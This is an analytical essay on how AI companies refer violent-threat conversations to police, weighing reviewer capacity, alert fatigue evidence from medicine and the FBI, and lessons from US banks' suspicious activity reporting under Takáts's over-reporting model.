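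In the worked example, the strict detector flags about 10,000 conversations and the loose one about 100,000. Suppose these arrive over three months, and each reviewer works 520 hours in that time and spends five minutes on each conversation. Under the strict setting, two reviewers would be busy about 81% of the time. Under the loose setting, the company would need 17 reviewers just to keep up and about 20 to leave them the same share of free time. Five minutes is optimistic for a conversation that may run to hundreds of messages.

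A company that loosens its detector without hiring more reviewers will build up a backlog of its own. It could clear the backlog by sending the police cases that nobody has read, but that would only move the queue to them. If it keeps the cases, the police don't know they exist. A threat that waits three days for a reviewer and one day for an officer is four days old when the police first look at it, but police records show a delay of one day.

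Even a short delay can make a referral useless for preventing an attack. Anthropic reported the July threat to bring explosives to its office only after the afternoon in question had passed, though it isn't clear whether the message had been waiting for a reviewer. A company that promises to refer imminent threats needs to review flagged messages within hours at most, including on nights and weekends, so it needs spare capacity, as an ambulance service does.

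A queue may be short because the company is looking for few kinds of harm. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Conversations showing those signs added nothing to the team's queue, however many there were.

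Complaints from users also add to the workload. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, set up a ChatGPT account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used it for conversations about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. It reported the 20 most harmful replies through OpenAI's online form and published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The silence could be due to a backlog, a policy of not answering, or a form that nobody monitors. Because the complaints were about the chatbot's replies rather than a dangerous user, the test is at most indirect evidence about how OpenAI handles threats.

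New safety features also take up reviewers' time. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced alerts to a contact chosen by the user, and staff aim to check each alert within an hour. If the same people also review threats against others, each self-harm case they take first delays their review of a possible attack, unless the company hires more reviewers.

Some failures to refer a user are not caused by a lack of capacity. OpenAI's staff had time to read and debate the Tumbler Ridge killer's account before the company decided against a referral, so more reviewers would have made no difference. A company with a low threshold and too few reviewers could miss the same person without anyone deciding whether to make a referral.

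## Alert fatigue: when false alarms lower attention

Alert fatigue is a decline in the attention that people give to each alert after many false or useless ones. An officer with plenty of time can still miss a real threat if, after months of false reports, they expect the next one to be false too. Hiring more officers shortens the queue, but it doesn't make them read each report more carefully.

### Four reasons a good report gets too little attention

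Researchers often use "alert fatigue" for any failure to respond to alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) surveys work on the teams that watch computer networks for intruders. It defines alert fatigue as emerging when any of three measures passes a tolerable level: the false positive rate, the share of alerts that nobody assesses, or the growth of the queue. Under this definition, a team that read alerts with perfect care would still have alert fatigue if it was too small to keep up. Distinguishing four explanations for the failure to respond is more useful.

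| Explanation | What has happened to the officer | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert fatigue | Many useless reports have lowered their attention | With ample time, they miss a strong report that they would catch among fewer false ones |
| Overload | They have no time to look | Their attention recovers when the queue shrinks, even if the share of false reports stays the same |
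| Low morale | They have stopped caring about the job | They also do worse at work that has nothing to do with alerts |
| Rational discount | They correctly expect this source to be wrong | They still act on its strong reports, and trust it more once its accuracy improves |

Child protection officers' complaints about "trash" tips would fit any of the four. A high override rate (the share of warnings that a doctor or nurse dismisses) would too, because many of those warnings deserve dismissal. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one participant said that staff didn't rely on their system's poor alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved there", which describes a rational discount. To detect fatigue, a researcher would have to put the same strong report into a mostly false batch and a mostly true one, and give people as much time as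 they wanted with both.

### Rare targets

Psychologists have come closest to that experiment with visual search, in which people look for an object among distractors. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original study, in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of pictures containing a target from 50% to 1%. People then missed 30% of the targets, up from 7%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect.

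Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They separated sensitivity, or how well people can tell targets from distractors, from the criterion, or how much evidence people need before they answer "target". When targets were rare, the criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, which means people were much less willing to report a target. Sensitivity did not reliably change.

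A higher criterion is partly a sensible response to rarity. Suppose that each picture gives the observer an evidence score. Scores for harmless pictures follow a bell curve centred on 0, and scores for targets a bell curve centred on *d*, both with a standard deviation of 1. Let *p* be the share of pictures with a target, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. The observer keeps total costs lowest by answering "target" whenever the score exceeds

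*d*/2 + ln[((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*F*/*M*)] / *d*

If *d* = 3, half the pictures contain a target, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off is 1.5 and the observer misses about 7% of targets. If only 1% of pictures contain a target, the best cut-off rises to about 3.03 and the observer misses about half the targets. But if a miss is also 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off returns to 1.5. So an officer who demands more evidence because threats are rare is making a mistake only if they give too little weight to the harm of missing one.

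Lapses of attention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of trials and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. This fits with a higher criterion if people answer "no target" by default when their minds wander.

The true effect is probably smaller than the average of 1.8. Smaller studies found larger shifts, a typical sign that researchers left weak results unpublished, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons. Most of the studies set the share of targets at 2% to 5%, so they are weak evidence about threats that turn up once in a thousand reports.

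The effect can even reverse. When Levari and colleagues made one category of item rarer and didn't tell people whether their answers were right, people widened the category to include milder cases. An officer who rarely sees a real threat and never learns how cases end might start to treat bad jokes as threats.

### Alarms with a poor record

People also respond less to an alarm that has often been wrong. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did a task like flying while an alert warned them of nearby aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with the alerts less and did better at the flying task. They had shifted their attention to where it was more useful, which looks more like a rational response to unreliable alerts than fatigue.

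Working air traffic controllers did not show the effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data for 497 alerts about possible collisions, of which 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often acted before the alert sounded because they were watching the same aircraft on radar. But an officer who opens a company's report usually has no independent view of the user, and police would consider a source that was right 53% of the time very good.

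Analysts in security operations centres, which defend organisations against hackers, face a ratio of false to real alarms closer to that of the police. *Cry Wolf* (2020) reports that intrusion detection software often produces false alarm rates above 95%. It offers other researchers a platform and real alarm data for experiments on analysts, partly because so few such experiments existed. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) compared two set-ups that differed only in how many irrelevant alerts analysts saw, but it did so to check whether its testing method could detect a difference, not to measure how much harm the extra alerts did. Much of the other evidence consists of analysts' own accounts of how false alarms feel, which can't show how many attacks they missed. One example is the qualitative study by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, cited in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*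 (2026).

### Repeated alerts

Medicine has the most field data. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous combinations of drugs, and in published studies doctors override 49% to 96% of its alerts. At two large American medical centres, the override rate for allergy warnings rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*. Fatigue could explain the rise, but so could a decline in the software's accuracy.

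*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tried to separate overload from desensitisation, the loss of response to an alert after seeing it many times. The study followed 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York for three and a half years. Their software showed them about 1.27 million reminders, such as those about vaccines, and 326,000 drug warnings. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

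Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each reminder for every additional reminder per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients or visits a year made no difference, which is evidence against simple overload as the explanation, though it is a crude measure of time pressure.

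Ancker and colleagues also looked for desensitisation by tracking six newly introduced reminders among 46 clinicians, and found that acceptance did not decline over time. In an earlier study that they cite, doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Familiarity alone therefore doesn't always make clinicians less responsive to an alert. Repeats about the same patient may do more harm because the clinician has already considered and rejected the advice. Ignoring the repeat is then often reasonable.

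The medical results are not entirely consistent. Clinicians who saw more drug warnings per visit were more likely to accept reminders, and a systematic review found no relation across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. The study of reminders was also observational, so clinicians who received many reminders may have differed in other ways from those who received few.

### Missed warnings at the FBI

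There is little direct evidence from police. The clearest statement comes from an internal FBI review of October 2016, described in the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Efforts* (2020). The review found that field offices had experienced "investigative desensitization" towards possible terrorist threats because so many were hoaxes, malicious accusations or reports about people with mental health problems. The audit reports no measurement of this desensitisation, nor how the reviewers told it apart from overload.

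In 2017 the FBI re-examined the terrorism assessments it had closed over the previous three years. An assessment is a limited inquiry to decide whether a tip deserves an investigation. About 6% of the closed assessments needed further work, often because agents had not interviewed the subject or had searched too few databases. Even if agents had become desensitised, they seem to have handled most cases adequately. But field offices were largely checking their own work, and one headquarters manager who reviewed a sample admitted choosing "easy" cases.

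In some individual failures, it looks as if someone discounted a repeated alert. In 2011 an agent closed an assessment of Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who later bombed the Boston Marathon with his brother, but set up a notification in case Tsarnaev travelled abroad. Tsarnaev then went to Russia. The agent may never have received the notification, but said he would not have acted on it because he had closed the case. His supervisors thought the trip warranted further investigation.

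The FBI also closed two tips about Nikolas Cruz before he killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018. In September 2017 a man reported a YouTube comment in which "nikolas cruz" wrote that he would become a "professional school shooter". Agents took the report seriously enough to interview the man who sent it, but they failed to get the information they needed to identify the commenter. They never asked Google, which owns YouTube and said it could have helped, according to the Miami Herald's *FBI call center*.

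On 5 January 2018 a woman who knew Cruz called the FBI's national tip line and said, "I know he is going to explode." The call-taker connected her call to the YouTube comment and discussed it with a supervisor, BuzzFeed News reported in *The FBI Says It Mishandled Multiple Tips About Nikolas Cruz*, but they closed the tip without recording why. The line had handled more than 1.4 million complaints in 2017 and passed on 20,000 to 30,000, or about 2%. Its staff were therefore looking for rare targets.

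Yet the call-taker noticed the warning and found the earlier one, so a simple lapse of attention doesn't explain the decision. The FBI's internal review found that staff focused on collecting information quickly so they could take the next call, according to Inside Edition's *FBI Releases Report Showing How They Ignored Warning Signs About Nikolas Cruz*. That suggests overload or badly chosen targets. Chris Swecker, a former senior FBI official, suspected that the line's civilian analysts lacked the investigative experience to recognise an urgent call. Fatigue may have contributed, but the events in these accounts can be explained without it.

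### How far the findings apply to police

Alert fatigue requires frequent exposure to alerts. The typical clinician in New York received over 5,000 reminders and warnings a year, and the FBI's tip line had just over 100 analysts for its 1.4 million complaints, or up to 14,000 each. Officers who work through CyberTipline reports all day are similarly exposed, but most local police forces probably receive too few of OpenAI's 200 or so referrals a quarter to tire of them. If such referrals become far more common, the risk of fatigue will be greatest at whatever central office receives them.

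Police work also differs from the laboratory in what officers learn about their decisions. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right, because this constantly reminded them how rare targets were. Officers who visit a user find out if the user was only joking, but they usually hear nothing more about a report they dismiss. They therefore get plenty of feedback about false alarms and almost none about misses. This imbalance may make officers more likely to dismiss reports, though no experiment in the review reproduced it.

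A doctor can dismiss a warning with a click, but the FBI requires its staff to review and document every possible terrorist threat, and some police forces have similar rules for many CyberTipline reports. Under such rules, fatigue would lead to shallow inquiries rather than unopened reports, so a statistic such as "100% of reports reviewed" would not show it.

Missing a target in an experiment has almost no consequences for a student, while missing a killer can lead to a public inquiry. This should make officers more willing to act on weak evidence. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets better when finding them earned a higher reward, but rarity still affected their performance more than reward did. Officers also lose hours to each false report right away, whereas blame for a miss comes later, if at all.

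It is uncertain how rare real threats are among reports to the police. *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026), by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, covers about 6,800 assessments of threats to life that the FBI opened and closed between 2018 and 2024. The FBI turned 12% of them into investigations. Psychologists would count 12% as rare, but agents open an assessment only after some initial sorting, and an investigation doesn't prove that a threat was real.

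If the laboratory findings apply, lowering the escalation threshold could cause even a police force with unlimited time to find fewer true reports. In the worked example, the strict setting gave the police 72 true reports, 26% of all the reports they received, and the loose setting gave them 76, or 3.7%. If officers missed 10% of the true reports under the strict setting, they would find about 65. Under the loose setting, they would find fewer if their miss rate rose above 15%, and only 53 if it reached 30%. Nobody has measured the miss rates of police officers, but an increase of five percentage points is small compared with those in the experiments.

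### Which remedies fit which mechanism

Sending fewer weak reports addresses all three mechanisms, since it makes real threats more common among the reports that remain, improves the source's record and reduces repetition. Ancker and colleagues suggest first cutting repeated alerts about the same patient. Police should be careful in copying this, because the later warnings about Tsarnaev and Cruz should have reopened their cases. A better approach would be to merge reports about one person into a single file that highlights what is new.

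Sorting alerts by urgency can preserve trust in the most serious ones even when the others are often false alarms. This works only while the top tier stays accurate, and it would soon become inaccurate if a company marked every report urgent. Hospitals have tried both urgency tiers and software that suppresses low-value warnings. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that these approaches proved feasible in single-site studies, but feasibility does not show that they prevent missed emergencies.

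A separate track record for each company, and for each kind of report it sends, would keep one company's mistakes from discrediting the others. With such records, officers who had seen Amazon's million useless reports would have had no reason to distrust OpenAI's. The record should give most weight to recent months, since a company's reports can improve quickly, as xAI's did. It would help officers judge how much to discount a source, but it wouldn't help them find the rare true report from a bad one.

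Rotating staff might reduce mind wandering, but real threats would be just as rare for the next officer. A newcomer also won't recognise a suspect who returns under a slightly different username. None of the studies discussed here tested rotation among police.

Officers could get feedback on how reports turned out, but telling them after each report that it was false could make them miss more real threats. Summaries at longer intervals may be safer. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect from such summaries, but all their data on this came from one publication. Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the search task, including having two people search together. The only one that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. These bursts also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.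 A police force could imitate them by regularly giving officers a practice batch of old reports, many of them about threats that proved real. The practice batches would also show how many real threats officers miss, a figure that no police force seems to have published.

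## What bank reporting shows about incentives to over-report

The number of weak reports the police receive depends partly on what a company risks by not reporting and what it risks by reporting too much. Since 1996, American banks have had to send suspicious activity reports (SARs) to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, when a transaction looks criminal. Regulators have fined banks many millions of dollars for failing to file reports, but no bank seems to have suffered seriously for filing too many. Thirty years of SARs are therefore useful evidence of how companies behave when under-reporting is much riskier than over-reporting, though weaker evidence of how valuable their reports are.

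### From an alert to a database

A suspicious activity report (SAR) usually begins when a bank's software flags unusual activity, such as several cash deposits just under $10,000. The Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind SARs, also requires banks to file a routine report when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. Splitting up a deposit to avoid that report is called "structuring" and is itself a reason for suspicion. After the software raises an alert, an analyst at the bank looks for an innocent explanation.

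According to FinCEN's review of fiscal year 2025, a bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on transactions that total at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of three things. The first is that the money is connected with laundering or another crime. The second is that the customer is trying to evade the Bank Secrecy Act. The third is that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

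The words "has reason to suspect" also cover a bank that suspected nothing but should have. The third ground is broad too, because it makes an unusual transaction reportable if the bank can't explain it. That threshold for escalation is far lower than OpenAI's, which requires an imminent and credible risk.

A bank generally has 30 days to file a SAR after it detects suspicious activity. Federal law protects the bank from being sued over the report and bars it from telling the customer that the report exists. In September 2026 five agencies reminded banks that this secrecy does not cover the underlying facts, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). A bank may ask a customer where money came from, or explain that it froze an account because it suspected fraud. Customers who are wrongly reported have the best reason to object, but they will still seldom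 learn of the report and would struggle to sue over it, so they put little pressure on the bank.

The SAR then goes into a database that 464 law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies can search. NCMEC has to route every CyberTipline report to some agency, whereas most SARs stay in the database until an investigator looks up a name. Users made 2.5 million searches through FinCEN's own search tool in fiscal year 2025, and federal agencies that have built the data into their own systems made another 61.4 million.

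### Two totals for one year

Financial institutions filed a record 4.105 million SARs in calendar year 2025, 8% more than in 2024, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025*. FinCEN's review gives 4.8 million for fiscal year 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025. The different dates can't explain the gap, because filings were rising and the earlier period should have the lower total.

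*More SARs, not better ones* (Butler, 2026), an article for the Thomson Reuters Institute, gives a better explanation. The 4.1 million covers only original SARs. It excludes follow-up reports on continuing activity and corrections to earlier reports, which together add about 20%. If filings were spread evenly through each calendar year, the fiscal year had about 4.03 million original SARs, and adding 20% gives 4.8 million. FinCEN's review therefore probably counts every filing, although Butler believes all of FinCEN's published figures count only originals.

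Banks and credit unions account for about 600,000 of the roughly 700,000-report difference between the two totals. This fits the explanation, since a bank can watch an account for years, while a money transfer shop may see a customer only once.

A few banks file much of the national total of SARs. The largest banks each file more than 500 a day, while the average community bank files less than one a week. A national rise may therefore reflect only a change in practice at a handful of banks, much as one division of Amazon accounted for a large part of the CyberTipline's AI-related reports.

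### What investigators get from the reports

FinCEN's most detailed figures are for criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. These investigators searched the database in 94% of their cases in fiscal year 2025, but only 11.7% of the investigations they opened began with a Bank Secrecy Act report of any kind. SARs accounted for 89.3% of those, so about one investigation in ten began with a SAR.

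Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers this a dismal return. He had no IRS total for 2025, so he assumed 2,631 investigations, the average of earlier years (Anthony, 2026, *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*). He misreads the 11.7% as the share that began with a SAR, though his figure of 275 is about what the correct share, 10.4%, would give. But three quarters of the 28.7 million reports in his title are routine reports of large cash transactions. Only 4.8 million are SARs, so his estimate means that about one SAR in 17,500 started an IRS investigation.

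That is still very few, but the IRS is only one of the agencies that use the database. The FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" Bank Secrecy Act reports in the same year. FinCEN did not publish how many of those cases began with a report, and Anthony suspects that the number is embarrassing or that the FBI refused to supply it. He also complains that FinCEN dropped its figures on Homeland Security investigations, left out the costs to banks and customers, and has not produced the full data the law requires. His guesses about the motive are unproven, but the missing FBI figure is needed to judge whether SARs uncover crimes or mainly help with cases already under way.

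The published measures of usefulness range from almost everything to almost nothing.

| Measure, fiscal year 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| IRS cases in which investigators searched the database | 94% |
| Surveyed users who found the data valuable | 91% |
| New IRS cases whose main subject had any report on file | 88.6% |
| Active FBI investigations linked to a SAR or cash report | 15.1% to 47.6%, depending on the programme |
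| New IRS investigations that began with a SAR | About 10% |
| SARs that started an IRS investigation | About 0.006%, using Anthony's estimate |

The last two rows describe the same 275 or so investigations, one as a share of all investigations and the other relative to the number of SARs. NCMEC's reports to the Irish police showed the same contrast.

The higher figures are also based on a broad definition of use. They include searches that found nothing and subjects who had a report on file, even if nobody learned anything from it. Two thirds of the IRS's subjects had a cash report, which a bank must file for any restaurant owner who deposits enough cash. To find out what the reports contributed, researchers would have to compare these subjects with similar people who were not under investigation, or establish whether investigators would have found the same evidence anyway.

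The survey reached about 1,400 users, and FinCEN warns in a footnote that response rates were below 80% and that it did not check whether the people who replied were typical. Anthony adds that officials will naturally value data that costs them nothing. Of the respondents, 86% said that the data had helped to open a new investigation, while 11.7% of IRS investigations began with a report. Both figures can be true, although Anthony sees a contradiction, because an investigator who had opened one case with the data's help and a hundred without it could truthfully say yes.

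Anthony argues more broadly that if reports mostly help once police already have a suspect, police could get a warrant for the bank records instead. He recalls William Fox, a former FinCEN director, describing how the FBI used the data to find a suspect's verified name and address. Investigators can also ask banks, through FinCEN, about named people they reasonably suspect of money laundering or terrorism. In fiscal year 2025 they sent 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses. These alternatives weaken the case for storing millions of reports in advance but don't defeat it, because a SAR also records why a bank became suspicious at the time and may be the only sign that there is anything to investigate.

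FinCEN's review does not give the share of SARs that any investigator has opened. Banks have also filed reports on marijuana businesses under special guidance since 2014. Jim Richards, who used to run Wells Fargo's anti-money-laundering programme, complains that after 12 years there is no clear public account of whether those reports led to anything.

### How fines can make reports worthless

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) offers an explanation of why banks might file so many SARs that are of little use. It presents a mathematical model of a bank and a government that each act in their own interest. The bank can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it a signal that is usually right. It can then report the transaction or stay silent, but a report cannot convey how strongly the bank suspects laundering. The government may investigate any transaction, though each extra investigation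 costs more than the last. It fines the bank only if it proves laundering that the bank did not report.

This example uses invented numbers that fit the model's equations. Of 1,000 transactions, 100 are laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The bank therefore finds 180 transactions suspicious, and 90 of them are laundering. The other 820 look harmless, but 10 of them are laundering. If the bank reports only the suspicious transactions, a reported transaction has a 50% chance of being laundering and an unreported one has a 1.2% chance.

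The government would then investigate reported transactions much more often. Suppose it investigates 82% of them and 2% of the rest, in line with the model's recommended proportion. It would carry out about 164 investigations and uncover 74 cases of laundering.

The bank has to decide what to do about a transaction that looks harmless. Let *q* be the chance that it is laundering after all, *I* the chance that the government investigates an unreported transaction, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of a report. Silence carries an expected fine of *qIF*, so the bank will report if

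*qIF* > *c*

If a report costs the bank $100, reporting a transaction it believes to be innocent costs as much as risking a fine of $410,000, because 1.2% of 2% of $410,000 is about $100. With a larger fine, reporting is cheaper, so the bank reports all 1,000 transactions. The reports then no longer help the government identify laundering, and the chance that a reported transaction is laundering falls back to the base rate of 10%. With the same 164 investigations, the government uncovers only about 16 cases.

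The fine can also be too small. If monitoring costs, say, $90 per transaction, the bank will not pay for monitoring unless the fine is large enough.

| Fine for an unreported case | What the bank does | Reports | Laundering cases uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about $7,300 | Does not monitor | 0 | 16 |
| $60,000 to $410,000 | Reports what looks suspicious | 180 | 74 |
| Above $410,000 | Reports everything | 1,000 | 16 |

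Between $7,300 and $60,000, the bank and the government keep changing their choices in response to each other. If the bank doesn't monitor, the government investigates more unreported transactions, which makes monitoring worthwhile for the bank. Once the bank monitors, the government investigates fewer of them, and the bank has no reason to continue monitoring.

Raising a low fine therefore improves reporting, but raising it too far makes the reports uninformative. This is worse than having no reports, because the bank pays for monitoring and paperwork that help nobody.

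Takáts's first remedy is to lower fines, but in some cases no fine produces useful reports. If monitoring costs $900 per transaction instead of $90, the bank needs a fine of at least $510,000 to make monitoring worthwhile, and at that level it would report everything. Takáts therefore proposes a fee for each report. A fee of $100 would double the cost of a report to $200. The bank would then monitor at fines above $520,000 but report everything only above $820,000, so a fine of $600,000 would produce useful reports.

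A more general reason for the fee is that each weak report also makes every other report less informative, but the bank that files it doesn't bear the resulting harm. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, since the fee is meant to make each bank think before filing rather than to raise revenue.

Two other results are less intuitive. The fine should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will already be investigating more unreported transactions. That raises the bank's expected fine, and also raising the fine itself could push the bank into reporting everything. Cheaper reporting can also leave no fine that works. In the original example, if software cut the cost of a report from $100 to $10, the bank would report everything at fines above $41,000 but would not monitor at fines below $51,000. The problem would disappear if monitoring also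 became ten times cheaper.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that a report carries no detail. A real SAR includes a written account of the facts, and the bank could indicate how suspicious it was. But a bank that fears a fine has little reason to label its own report as weak, and an investigator can't easily check how the transaction looked to the bank at the time.

The model also assumes that the government uses reports to choose whom to investigate. An investigator who searches the database for a particular name never sees the weak reports about other people. Over-reporting should therefore make SARs less useful mainly for finding new suspects, and do less harm when investigators look up a particular person.

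### Does the evidence support the model?

Takáts compared his predictions with American data from 1996 to 2004. Fines rose steeply, and FinCEN's own fines for missing SARs went from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of SARs from banks grew by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined.

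This is what the model predicts when fines are too high, but it is weak evidence. The data cover one country over a few years, when prosecutors may have moved to other work, especially counterterrorism. Takáts also had to assume that the amount of laundering stayed about the same, which nobody can measure well.

In 2005 FinCEN warned that banks increasingly saw filing more suspicious activity reports as the way to avoid trouble, whether or not the conduct was suspicious. Regulators call this defensive filing, which means reporting a weak case to avoid being blamed for not reporting it. The warning is good evidence that banks had a motive to over-report, though FinCEN did not measure how many reports were defensive.

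*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) provides a stronger test, from Italy. It uses a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change in reporting at banks the authorities had inspected with the change at other banks over the same period, so that a nationwide rise in reporting doesn't distort the result. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities followed up with an intervention. The increase included both high-quality and weak reports, and Gara and colleagues concluded that oversight raised the quantity of information without lowering its quality.

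This is good evidence against the idea that pressure on banks always produces junk reports. It is consistent with Takáts's model, in which pressure helps at first, and Italian banks may not have reached the point where it starts to do harm. An inspection also differs from a fine for failing to report, which gives a bank a reason to report but no guidance on what to look for. Inspectors can examine how a bank monitors its customers and make it improve.

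American incentives still favor over-reporting at least as much as they did in 2006. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in three cases in fiscal year 2025, and another $125 million on UBS Financial Services in August 2026. Richards told Butler that nobody has ever got into trouble for filing too much and that he doubts anyone will. Butler advises banks to file when in doubt.

Butler still expects AI agents to make the problem worse. A small team that now handles a few cases a week could handle dozens if agents screened the cases and wrote the reports, and Richards predicts more SARs rather than better ones. This is a forecast, but it follows from the model if AI makes reports easier to produce without equally improving the judgment behind them.

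### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators issued guidance to discourage several defensive habits. JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* explains that the guidance clarified what the law requires without changing it.

The first habit concerned structuring. Many banks thought they had to report any customer whose smaller cash transactions added up to more than $10,000, so they reported shops and restaurants that simply made several deposits a day. The guidance says a bank needs some reason to suspect the customer was trying to avoid a cash report. It could prevent many weak SARs, since about 1.25 million of all SARs filed in fiscal year 2025 mentioned structuring.

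Banks had also believed that they must review a customer again 90 days after every SAR to see whether the activity had continued. They can now rely on their ordinary monitoring instead. Richards notes that this change won't affect the reported total of SARs, because that total never included follow-up reports. The change could still reduce FinCEN's larger figure of 4.8 million.

The third clarification may matter most for incentives. Regulators used to expect banks to explain in writing why they had not filed a SAR, and some enforcement lawyers second-guessed decisions that a bank had not justified at length. Deciding not to file could therefore take as much work as filing. Banks no longer have to document these decisions, and if they choose to, a short statement is usually enough. In Takáts's terms, the old practice offset part of the cost of filing a report, which was the main deterrent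 to filing.

In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed a larger reform, which is not yet final. Under the proposal, banks would concentrate on higher-risk customers and activities. Once a bank had set up a proper programme against money laundering, regulators would generally act only against "significant or systemic" failures to carry it out. FinCEN also acknowledged that no institution can detect and report every illicit transaction, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. In July the Federal Reserve proposed matching rules for the banks it supervises.

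This would reduce the risk that a single missed report leads to a fine, as Takáts recommended. But the proposal does not change the rules on when to file a SAR, nor would it make law enforcement publish more about how it uses the reports, as the consultancy K2 Integrity points out. The proposal also refers to producing "highly useful information", which worries some banks. Compliance Alliance objects in *Something Happening Here…What It Is Ain't Exactly Clear* that a bank can control the quality of its reports but not whether an investigator uses them well. In late October, people still disagreed about whether the proposal would make supervision smarter or merely weaker, according to Haque (2026) in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*.

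Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the department was also considering raising the dollar amounts that trigger SARs and cash reports, and might take into account how long a bank has known a customer (PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026)). Anthony wants much higher thresholds, with inflation as the benchmark.

A higher reporting threshold would reduce the number of reports, but it would filter out small payments rather than weak suspicions. A bank would no longer have to report a suspicious payment just under the new limit, but it would still have the same incentive to report a large payment that it thought was probably innocent. Criminals can also split their payments to stay under a fixed limit. Taking account of how long the bank has known the customer seems a better way to filter out weak suspicions, because a bank with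 years of records can more easily tell when activity is unusual for that customer.

These reforms reduce the pressure to file, but none of them penalizes a bank for filing a useless report, so a cautious compliance officer still has more to fear from missing one SAR than from filing many pointless ones. The guidance has not yet been in force for a full calendar year, so it is too early to tell whether banks have changed their behaviour.

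### How far AI companies resemble banks

AI companies' incentives most resemble those of banks when the reports concern child sexual abuse material. As with banks, the law fines AI companies for failing to report but not for sending useless reports, which cost very little to send. In Takáts's model, these conditions make over-reporting likely, and Meta has blamed the law for some of its own useless tips. But an AI company can be fined only for failing to report what it actually knows about, whereas a bank can break the law by missing something it had reason to suspect. An AI company can therefore reduce its risk of a fine by looking less for this material, while a bank cannot safely look less for suspicious activity.

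AI companies have no duty to report threats of violence and face no fine for failing to do so. Public blame can have the same effect as a fine, because a company that stays silent about a killer faces headlines and an apology to the victims' town, while a needless police visit to a harmless user rarely makes the news. OpenAI loosened its criteria within weeks of the Tumbler Ridge killings, a change in the direction the model predicts. The old threshold may have been too high, so the change doesn't show that OpenAI now reports too much. If it was too high, the pressure helped, as it seems to have done in Italy.

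The usefulness of SARs is a much weaker guide to the usefulness of AI companies' reports, because a SAR can stay useful for years. Investigators searching for a suspect's name may find an old SAR that connects him to an account or a business partner they didn't know about. But a warning that someone plans to attack a school on Friday is of little use the following week. A ten-day queue would hardly affect most SARs, but it would make many warnings of violence useless for preventing an attack.

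A weak SAR takes up almost no police time until somebody searches for the person named in it, so FinCEN can store millions of them without creating a queue. But an officer has to read a weak warning of violence straight away to find out that it is weak. The low share of SARs that lead to investigations is therefore easier to tolerate than the same share would be among warnings of violence.

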